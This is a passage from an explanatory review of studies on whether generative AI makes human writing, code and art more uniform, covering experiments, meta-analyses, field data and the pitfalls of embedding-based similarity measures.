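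Another 600 people each read about six stories and rated them from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had received ideas from AI. Stories by writers who could get one AI idea scored 5.4 per cent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 3.7 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and could be developed into a book. For writers who could get five ideas, the gains were 8.1 per cent for novelty, or about a third of a point, and 9.0 per cent for usefulness, or a little under half a point.

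The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before writing, everyone had taken the Divergent Association Task, which asks people to name unrelated nouns. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and made the stories seem up to 26.6 per cent better written. The ideas made little difference among high scorers, so the low scorers caught up with them. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that the ideas made the best stories better than what the most creative people could write alone.

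They then gave each story an embedding and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores in the group that worked alone spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. This comparison is rough, because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

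Access to more ideas did not restore the lost variety, perhaps because the ideas all came from the same short request and resembled one another. Stories by people who worked alone scored 82.85 for similarity to a GPT-4 idea on their topic, though the writers had not seen it. Access to the ideas brought stories closer to the model's suggestions, raising the score by about 4 points.

These scores cannot distinguish borrowed plots from borrowed phrases. Writers had to retype any sentence they wanted to keep, which probably discouraged copying. Each group's average also combined stories on all three topics, and a sea story cannot share many events with a jungle story. Some of the added similarity may therefore come from a shared tone or story structure.

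### Better for each writer, narrower for everyone

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each person leaves the group worse off. In overfishing, for example, each boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does so, the fish run out. Similarly, writers who learn that AI raises their ratings have a reason to use it whatever other writers do. If they all use it, publishers receive stories that are better on average but more alike.

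The experiment measured each writer's gain and the loss of variety, but it did not test whether readers as a whole end up worse off. Judges read stories drawn at random from all three groups, so most saw assisted stories beside unassisted ones. If nearly every writer used the same model, readers might tire of the results and the bonus for novelty might shrink. Writers who avoided the model would then stand out, giving others a reason to stop using it. The dilemma is therefore most serious where people judge works one at a time and nobody rewards a writer for being different.

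Readers may also give less credit for AI-assisted work. When the judges learned which writers had received ideas from AI, they rated those writers' claim to own their stories at least a quarter lower. This can discourage people from using AI only if readers know about the AI use.

### How large is the effect across studies?

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334. To get *d*, researchers take the gap between the averages of two groups and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

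If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, an AI-assisted work picked at random has about a 59 per cent chance of being more like the rest of its group than a random unassisted work is like its own. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent. Most people would not notice such a difference between two works, but De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that it could still matter because so many people use similar systems.

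However, a *d* of 0.334 does not measure how many ideas a group loses. A group could lose its few strangest ideas while its average similarity barely changed, and those might be the ones worth having for an inventor or a publisher. The figure also mixes similar wording with similar ideas, because many of the pooled studies compared embeddings and others had experts judge the variety of meanings.

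An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of variety, 0.86 on a nearly identical scale. At that size, a piece of assisted work would be more typical than an unassisted one about 73 per cent of the time. But the figure came from only six measurements in four studies, and one of the four seems to have compared people's stories with stories that models wrote alone. Without the most extreme result, the figure fell to 0.66. The later analysis is a better guide because it has ten times as many measurements.

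Holzner and colleagues also compared the creativity of individual works in 21 comparisons. People working with AI did better by 0.27, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 0.53. People without special expertise gained 0.65, while academics and business people had no measurable gain. This fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that less creative writers gained most.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found that the loss of variety was greatest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller when they listed uses for an object such as a paperclip. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, people probably rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when the task demands a specific solution. The studies mostly covered text, and there was too little work on music to draw any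 conclusion about it.

### Rewriting the model's draft

Doshi and Hauser gave their writers only a ready-made idea, but people normally go back and forth with an assistant. Jo and Raghavan (2026) allowed for this in two randomised trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with a fixed list of features. Half the people in each trial had a chat assistant, GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once and could ask for anything.

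Most participants asked the AI for a complete draft, including 91 per cent of the story writers. These drafts were very alike, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts, asked for changes or started again. Measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43 per cent more alike than the finished texts.

By the end of the editing, the assisted stories shared hardly more words and phrases with one another than the unassisted ones did, but most of the embedding models still scored them as more alike. Jo and Raghavan conclude that the writers had varied their phrasing while the deeper narrative structure and style stayed more uniform. Some of the embedding models respond more to style than to content, though, so the remaining similarity may not lie entirely in the plots.

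The story writers also had up to five minutes to plan before the assistant appeared. Their stories could still have ended up similar, even with different plans, if the model's draft replaced the plan or filled in its details in the usual way. For the camera pitches, even the wording stayed more alike to the end. A short text that has to mention the zoom and the colours leaves little room to rephrase, which fits de Rooij and Biskjaer's finding about constrained tasks.

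### Rewarding people for being different

Online workers who earn a flat fee have little reason to improve on their first usable draft. Jo and Raghavan suspected that experiments that pay this way exaggerate the effect of AI, and that someone applying to a competitive college would try harder to stand out. They therefore offered bonuses. Half the people in each trial imagined entering a contest with thousands of entries, and only the most original would earn a bonus. The others imagined taking a writing class, and anyone whose work was good enough would earn one.

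Among people with the assistant, the contest made the camera pitches clearly more varied when measured with six of the seven embedding models. The results for stories mostly pointed the same way, but that trial was half the size, and the difference was too small to be sure of. In both trials, the assisted writers' work remained less varied than that of people writing alone.

Contestants rewarded for originality mainly copied less from the assistant. For the pitches, the researchers counted three-word runs that came from the assistant's replies and that the user had not typed first. These runs made up 87 per cent of a typical pitch when the bonus rewarded quality and 67 per cent when it rewarded originality. Better prompting seems to have mattered less, since story writers in the contest spent up to 50 per cent longer writing their prompts without a matching gain in variety.

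Story writers who copied little text from the assistant produced work about as varied as that of people without it, although they still sent it nearly three requests each on average. But people chose how much to copy, and those who copied little may have been more inventive or confident to begin with. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more. They may have had other goals, such as finishing quickly, but their experience did not make their writing more distinctive.

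A language model marked the pitches for technical quality, and those from the contest scored somewhat lower than those from the class. Weaker writing does not explain all of the gain in variety, because the contest pitches were also more varied than class pitches with the same mark. The contest and the class had different instructions as well as different bonuses, so it is unclear whether the money or the advice to stand out made the difference.

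### Essays that take no side

Essays can be alike in the opinions they express. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a randomised experiment in which 100 Americans wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Of these, 45 wrote without AI and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write much of their text, and the rest took little or no text from it. The first half were the heavy users described earlier, who found their essays less creative and less in their own voice.

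The researchers had another language model classify each essay as arguing for, against or neither. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20 per cent, for example, would have become about 34 per cent. The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns, and used more statistics and expert opinion and less personal experience.

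When an essay becomes neutral, the writer's argument has changed, and varying the phrasing would not restore it. If many people let a model write their essays, readers could miss a disagreement that still exists among the writers. But people were not randomly assigned to be heavy or light users. Those with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case the model would have caused only part of the difference.

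The same paper includes a stricter test of editing, based on 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised by hand after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three commercial models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

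In one example, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A writer skimming the edited version for typos could easily miss the reversal.

### Which part of the work should the person keep?

*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, brings together four of their studies, including the one on short stories. In another, people wrote captions for cartoons, as in the *New Yorker* contest. Using AI to come up with captions made the captions more alike. When people came up with the captions and AI only helped to choose among them, the captions were about as varied as those people wrote and chose unaided. In a further study, among the arrangements that used AI, stories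 varied most when people produced the ideas and AI did the drafting.

In the remaining study, a crowd of people and one person working with AI proposed ways to reuse waste materials. The crowd's ideas, such as interlocking bricks made from foundry dust and waste plastic, were more novel, but the judges preferred the AI-assisted ideas for overall quality. One person's ideas are likely to be less varied than a crowd's with or without AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of AI. When the person told the model to tackle a different problem each time, the novelty ratings rose to about the crowd's level.

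Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, separated the stages more finely. They passed each story along a chain of six steps. Someone planned it, someone else wrote it, and then it went through two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, took each step. In some chains people did everything, in some the model did, and in the others people did one kind of step and the model did the rest. The researchers measured variety by the average distance between the final stories that different chains wrote from the same opening prompt:

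| Steps that people did | Average distance between stories | Share of the gap between all-AI and all-human chains closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0% |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | 7% |
| Writing | 0.28 | 26% |
| Planning | 0.36 | 49% |
| Revising | 0.40 | 62% |
| All | 0.53 | 100% |

Human reviewers hardly changed the result, because the model did not have to act on their comments. First drafts were equally varied whether people wrote them or planned them, but the model's revisions removed more of the variety introduced by writers than by planners. A plan sets out the events the model has to include, and most of those events survived.

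Readers gave all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35. Stories that people had revised averaged 4.54. Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it added variety and kept creativity at the level of the all-AI stories. The evidence on creativity is thin, though. The planning group had 24 chains, and its stories did not differ significantly in creativity from either the all-AI or the all-human stories.

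The study is better at showing how the two kinds of sameness arise. A language model labelled each change in the all-human and all-AI chains. In the all-AI chains, 44 per cent of changes were paraphrases and another 10 per cent added detail to something already there. People more often dropped a part of the story or gave it a different role. Two all-AI chains that started from a prompt about a machine becoming conscious both ended with a researcher who treats the machine as compensation for a lost daughter. One all-human chain described the machine's own awakening, and another was about scientists who feared it.

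The all-AI stories became slightly more varied with each revision, as measured by embeddings, but their plots barely changed. A user who asks an assistant to make a finished draft "more original" may therefore get new wording but much the same plot.

### Seeing AI ideas without asking for them

Many people who never use an AI assistant still see what assistants produce. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, tested this passive exposure with 844 volunteers, many of whom came from a newsletter for creative professionals. Each volunteer saw a few unusual uses for an object such as a tyre, ranked them and then suggested one of their own. In the comparison group, all the examples came from earlier volunteers in that group. In the other groups, some or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Each new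 idea became an example for the next people in a chain, and a new chain began after every 20 people.

When people saw only human examples, ideas grew more alike from one participant to the next, because people kept building on the last few suggestions. With many AI examples, ideas stopped growing more alike. The full collection of ideas was also more varied than in the comparison group, whether or not the AI examples were labeled. A small number of AI examples had little or no effect. Individual ideas were no more original in any group, according to a program trained on human ratings. Each answer was a single short idea, so the differences probably reflect what people suggested more than how they wrote.

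This seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser, but the comparison groups explain much of the difference. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers never saw each other's stories, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers were already influencing one another. Ideas from a model can add variety to a group whose members are copying each other, and reduce it among people who would otherwise work separately. A brainstorming meeting is closer to the first situation, and thousands of students writing the same essay at home are closer to the second.

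The activity may matter too, since the volunteers had no button to press or draft to accept, and using an AI idea took about as much effort as ignoring it. How much they relied on AI ideas also varied from person to person. Labeling an idea as AI-generated made people who considered themselves uncreative less likely to follow it, but had no effect on people who rated themselves as highly creative.

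### What remains when the tool is gone?

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment in which 61 college students did creative tasks in a laboratory over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students with ChatGPT did better for five days. When they had to work without it on the seventh day, and again 30 days after the experiment, their performance fell back to its starting level. But their answers were still more alike than those of the students who had never used it, which suggests that ChatGPT had done more than supply ready-made text.

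The paper concludes that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but a month is too short to show a long-run effect, and with 61 students, a few people with similar habits could sway the result. It is also unclear what the students kept. They might have remembered particular suggestions, whose influence would fade as the tasks changed, or picked up a way of laying out an answer, which could make their texts score as similar even when the ideas differed.

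De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the few studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had worked with AI. People's work was still more alike, even though they could not simply repeat their earlier answers. The researchers liken this to fixation, a psychological effect in which seeing examples limits what people think of next. Examples from other people also cause fixation, but a popular model can show similar examples to many people at once. The researchers call the evidence for lasting effects preliminary.

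## Has work outside the laboratory become more alike?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't decide who uses AI, so they usually compare work from before and after a tool came out, then try to rule out other reasons for any change. The usual dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis found a small but significant loss of variety in such comparisons, though it was based on only a few studies.

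### College application essays

The largest study of essays is by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*. They analysed the personal statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to an earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, the essays went to four American universities.

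After the release, the wording of the essays became more varied, but their ideas became more alike. Sentences within an essay grew closer in meaning, and so did whole essays by different applicants. For example, if ten applicants each described a sports injury that taught them resilience, but used a wider vocabulary than before, a count of different words would rise even though the essays told much the same story.

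Human and AI raters found the later essays more creative. In the researchers' analysis, richer wording explained the higher ratings and outweighed the effect of more similar ideas, even when raters considered many essays together. An admissions officer could therefore read many of these essays without noticing that their ideas had become more alike.

A comparison of dates can't show that AI caused the change, so Moon and colleagues added three controlled experiments, which included some of the applicants. AI use produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. In people's own writing, varied words tended to go with varied ideas, but in the models' writing this link was weaker or reversed.

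The experiments make AI a likely cause, but they do not show how much of the change in the real essays it explains. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended most race-conscious admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. More applicants may then have chosen that subject, which would make their essays more alike even if none of them used a chatbot. This could help explain why the change was strongest among minority applicants. Unequal access to writing help is another possible reason. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that students who can't get tutors and essay coaches may use language models instead.

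Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports a similar trend in a smaller review, where the language of tens of thousands of essays sent to one selective college became more alike after 2022.

### Stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, 2025) looked at how much the complexity of writing varies. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. Including the texts for their other tests, they collected more than 880,000.

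They scored each text on five features, such as how often it repeats words, how many words it uses only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated the variance for each month, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. The variance would be high if half of a month's stories were plain and half were ornate, and low if all were moderately ornate. The scores describe style, so two texts with similar scores can express entirely different ideas.

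The variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. In the research abstracts, it was already falling, and then fell nearly three times as fast. In local news, it dropped at the release, but the evidence that it kept declining was only just statistically significant.

To look for a link between the declines and AI, the researchers ran a program called Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then tested whether the past share of flagged texts, combined with past variance, predicted the variance better than past variance alone. It did for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news.

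The result for the stories is less solid than it looks. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated 41 parameters from 62 months of data, and the data ended only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. This kind of test also can't rule out something else that changed before the variance did, such as text length. One of the five features is the share of different words in a text, and *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* notes that this measure is sensitive to length. Stories that became more uniform in length could therefore seem more uniform in complexity.

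The paper's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21 to 50 per cent, comes from a separate experiment, not from the websites. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The variance of the Reddit stories halved when Llama 3 rephrased them. Most other combinations of text, model and instruction gave smaller falls. The variance of the abstracts rose by 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected their grammar, but that rise was not statistically significant. The models clearly caused the change in this experiment, but they rewrote every text. Real writers use AI on some texts and reject some of its edits, so the effect on a whole website should be smaller.

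The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, and 87 per cent scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. But a high score does not guarantee that the writer's opinion is unchanged. The grammar edit that reversed a student's view of self-driving cars changed only a few words.

The rewriting also removed clues about the writers. Programs that guessed an author's age group, sex, political party or personality from the original texts did worse on the rewritten ones, and they more often classified the author as older, male or a Democrat. The researchers had trained the programs only on unedited text, so some loss of accuracy was likely, but that alone would not explain why the errors were skewed toward particular groups.

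### Shared code, separate methods

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a data science competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change of subject can't explain why their programs become more alike.

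One sign of convergence was the growing use of 42 as a "seed", a number that programs often set so that other people can reproduce their random choices. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 92 per cent in May 2026. Burtch's equations imply that the share was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and about 1.2 a month after it.

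Burtch then compared the code's literal text, such as variable names and commands. Burtch also compared the programs' methods, using embeddings designed for code, which put programs close together when they solve a problem the same way. The literal text became more alike within contests. Its effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the programs differed, fell from about 33 to about 28 by May 2026, according to the equations. The effective rank of the methods stayed at about 25 or 26.

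The code converged most in routine parts, such as loading data and drawing charts, and not at all in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell an assistant which algorithm to use but let it choose the random seed and the variable names, so the model's defaults make their code more alike only in the parts they don't specify. This could also explain why the admissions essays changed in a different way, since an applicant who asks for an essay about resilience leaves most of the ideas to the model.

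The conclusion that methods did not converge needs some qualification. When Burtch estimated each contest's AI use from the style of its code comments, methods were slightly more similar in contests with more AI use, though the difference was about half as large as for the literal text. Kaggle also ranks contestants publicly, so they have more reason to look for something others have missed than a programmer who only wants a bug fixed.

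### How text length can look like convergence

Several of these studies measure similarity as the average cosine between embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that this score can change when people write more or less, even if their ideas stay the same. Their main example is an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservatives on a Reddit forum sounded more alike after late 2022, while liberals on a similar forum had changed far less.

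The problem is in the embeddings. If each comment is an arrow of length 1, the average cosine of all the pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the average arrow. Arrows that point in many directions nearly cancel out, so their average is short. But some models produce arrows that all lean in one direction whatever the text is about, and longer texts lean further. Liu's original study used DeBERTa, a general language model that was never trained to compare texts. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.92 under DeBERTa and 0.11 under mpnet, which was trained for that purpose.

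To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, which kept the commenters and topics the same. DeBERTa's score rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the change the original study reported among conservatives.

The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Suppose a similarity score falls from 0.93 to 0.92 to 0.91 over three years because comments are getting shorter, then stays at 0.91. A researcher who extends the earlier trend would expect 0.90 and then 0.89. The actual scores are higher, so something seems to have made people more alike, when the only change is that comments stopped getting shorter.

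Liu and Shu checked this with a placebo, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from either forum and any month. This kept the pattern of lengths but removed any connection with the original author, politics or date. The replacements still reproduced 81 per cent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu sorted comments into five bands by length and compared them only within each band, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of three embedding models.

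The same false signal appeared in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, similarity as measured by DeBERTa jumped on two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux. Answers there had also grown longer, from an average of 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. Similarity rose even more in the placebo than in the real answers, so the data showed no increase attributable to AI.

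News events, like length, can distort the comparison. Comments about politics became more alike during weeks of major news because people were discussing the same event, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. A researcher who only compares the years before and after 2022 could mistake a busy news year for the influence of AI.

When text length is accounted for, neither political group's writing became more uniform after ChatGPT's release. The two groups' writing had grown more similar between 2019 and 2022, before the release, so online writing can converge without chatbots. The data cover only two forums, and people may seldom use AI to argue about politics.

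### Which studies are exposed?

Liu and Shu rated 31 studies of sameness by how open they were to this error. They counted a study as exposed if they rated the risk as medium or higher:

| Source of the embeddings | Exposed studies that compare groups | Exposed studies that compare periods |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
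| Model trained to compare sentences | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The safest studies compare groups at one time, preferably randomly assigned, using embeddings made for the purpose. Comparisons over time are riskier even with good embeddings, because the length of people's writing rarely stays constant. The studies rated as exposed include the earlier version of the admissions study and the study of whether newer models' answers have become more alike.

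This rating doesn't mean that the result is wrong. Admissions essays usually have a word limit, which restricts how much their length can change, and the controlled experiments independently support the finding. But if AI helped applicants write closer to the limit, the added length could explain some of the rise in similarity between whole essays. A placebo like Liu and Shu's would show how much. Sourati and colleagues' variance figures don't depend on embeddings, so this error can't affect them, though length causes a different problem for them.

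### A correction that can reverse the answer

A common remedy is centring, in which researchers subtract the average embedding from every text's embedding to remove the shared lean, then rescale the result to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which GPT-4's ideas had made people's stories more alike. Before centring, the effect appeared with all three embedding models, including DeBERTa, so random assignment had protected the result even from poor embeddings. After centring, the effect reversed with all three, and the AI-assisted stories seemed more varied than the unaided ones.

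If the average of all the stories is the bullseye of a target, the AI-assisted stories land close to it and the unaided ones land farther out. Subtracting the average measures each story's position from the bullseye, which does no harm. Rescaling then moves every story to the same distance from the bullseye. This makes the AI-assisted stories as spread out as the others, so small chance differences between them count as large ones.

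Liu and Shu recommend measuring how far each story lies from the centre of its own group, without rescaling. On that measure the AI-assisted stories were again more alike. The warning also applies to Burtch's study, the only one of the 12 comparisons over time that centred its embeddings. Its finding that Kaggle contestants' methods stayed varied would be more convincing if it held up on a measure without rescaling. None of the 12 adjusted its similarity scores for length, as far as Liu and Shu could verify.

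### Art platforms

The evidence on pictures is more mixed than on text. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises Zhou and Lee's 2024 study of a large art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced more novel work, and viewers were more likely to mark their pictures as favourites, but the average novelty of content across the platform fell.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, asked which of 31,076 digital artists were producing the most unusual subjects. They turned the subject matter of each picture into text and then into a point in space. If the points were pins in a board with an elastic band stretched around them all, the pins touching the band would be the most extreme works. They counted these works for artists who used AI and for similar artists who did not, from August 2021 to December 2023.

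The two groups were alike until the autumn of 2022. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that anyone can download and modify, the AI users' band grew faster. The extreme works also came from more people. Before AI, the top tenth of the people who made extreme works produced about 35 per cent of them. By the end of 2023, that share had fallen to about 23 per cent among AI users but stayed above 30 per cent among the other artists.

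AI users made more extreme works because they made more pictures. When the researchers adjusted for the number of pictures each group made, AI users had about 2 per cent fewer extreme works than non-users. For example, an artist who posts ten pictures a month instead of two may add one strange picture and seven ordinary ones. The platform then gains an unusual picture while its average picture becomes more typical, so this result is compatible with Zhou and Lee's.

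The study deliberately left out visual style, so it can't test the painters' complaint that AI pictures all have the same polish. The band also doesn't measure crowding in the middle. Most of the artists were hobbyists, and the researchers identified AI users mainly from the artists' own tags. Artists who adopted AI may also have differed from the rest in ways that matching did not capture.

Users can cause sameness too. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that the prompts on one image platform grew less varied even as the number of users rose quickly. Pictures also looked more alike when their prompts shared more wording. Guides and community tags help people get attractive images, but they also spread the same phrases.

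Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied people who build on one another's AI pictures. The website Artbreeder holds daily "remix parties", where everyone starts from one image and alters it or any later entry. Across 130,882 images from 368 parties, as a party went on, entries became less novel, remixes differed less from their sources, and images drifted towards the site's dominant style, the portrait. Pictures had drifted in a similar way when two models redrew them from captions without human involvement, but on Artbreeder people chose every step.

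This does not show that AI was the cause, because the study had no parties without AI for comparison, and chains of people who copy one another without AI also tend to simplify what they pass on. Larger parties produced more novel images, though less detailed ones. More novel images also got more likes, but other users were no more likely to build on them.

### Research topics

There is less evidence about what scientists choose to study. Burtch describes an analysis by Gartenberg and colleagues of submissions to a major academic journal. They argue that the pressure to publish may lead researchers to use AI to write more papers, which are less well written and cover a narrower range of topics. One journal is a small sample of science, and a narrower range of submissions could also reflect a fashion in the field. AI agents that proposed research ideas also stayed close to the papers they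 started from, but scientists can ignore such proposals.

### Could shared tools narrow thought?

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) suggest that language models could gradually standardise how people write, what opinions they hold and how they reason, which would be a larger change than any of these studies has measured.

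Their argument begins with training, which favours frequent patterns in data that overrepresent rich, English-speaking societies. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models to write and solve problems. Users adopt some of the phrasing and opinions they see, and in one experiment people who wrote with a deliberately biased model moved towards its view. What users write ends up on the web, where developers collect data for the next models, so each generation of models could be trained on less varied data than the last.

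The researchers expect this to matter because varied groups can solve problems that groups of similar people cannot, even when the similar people are individually more able. They also argue that chatbots differ from the earlier technologies people have worried about since Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. Readers still have to interpret the information they get from books and search engines, whereas a chatbot can do the interpreting and produce a finished argument.

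Parts of this argument have good support. Models return to common answers, and people who work with them produce more similar work on average. The evidence that people also think more alike is much weaker. Most of the paper's evidence about reasoning concerns models, not their users. In one example, GPT-4o learned to classify vehicles more slowly when it reasoned step by step, but that isn't evidence that its users reason in fewer ways. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet followed people for long enough to learn how years of use affect memory and reasoning, or whether any effects are reversible.

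Similar wording is also poor evidence of similar thinking. Sourati's own rewriting experiment changed style while mostly preserving meaning, and the Kaggle contestants came to write similar code without clearly converging on the same methods. The admissions essays are the best field evidence that ideas have converged, but a personal statement is a single document written to win admission. It may show what applicants think a university wants to read, and AI could change that without changing how they think about their own lives.

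The feedback loop is also uncertain. Developers can filter their training data, buy new human writing or reward variety, and writers who notice that everyone sounds alike have a reason to sound different. The researchers themselves accept that some uniformity is useful, since a shared standard language makes cooperation easier and can reduce prejudice against dialects. To test the forecast, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users for several years and compare how varied their unaided work is, so that they don't mistake the model's contribution for a change in the person.
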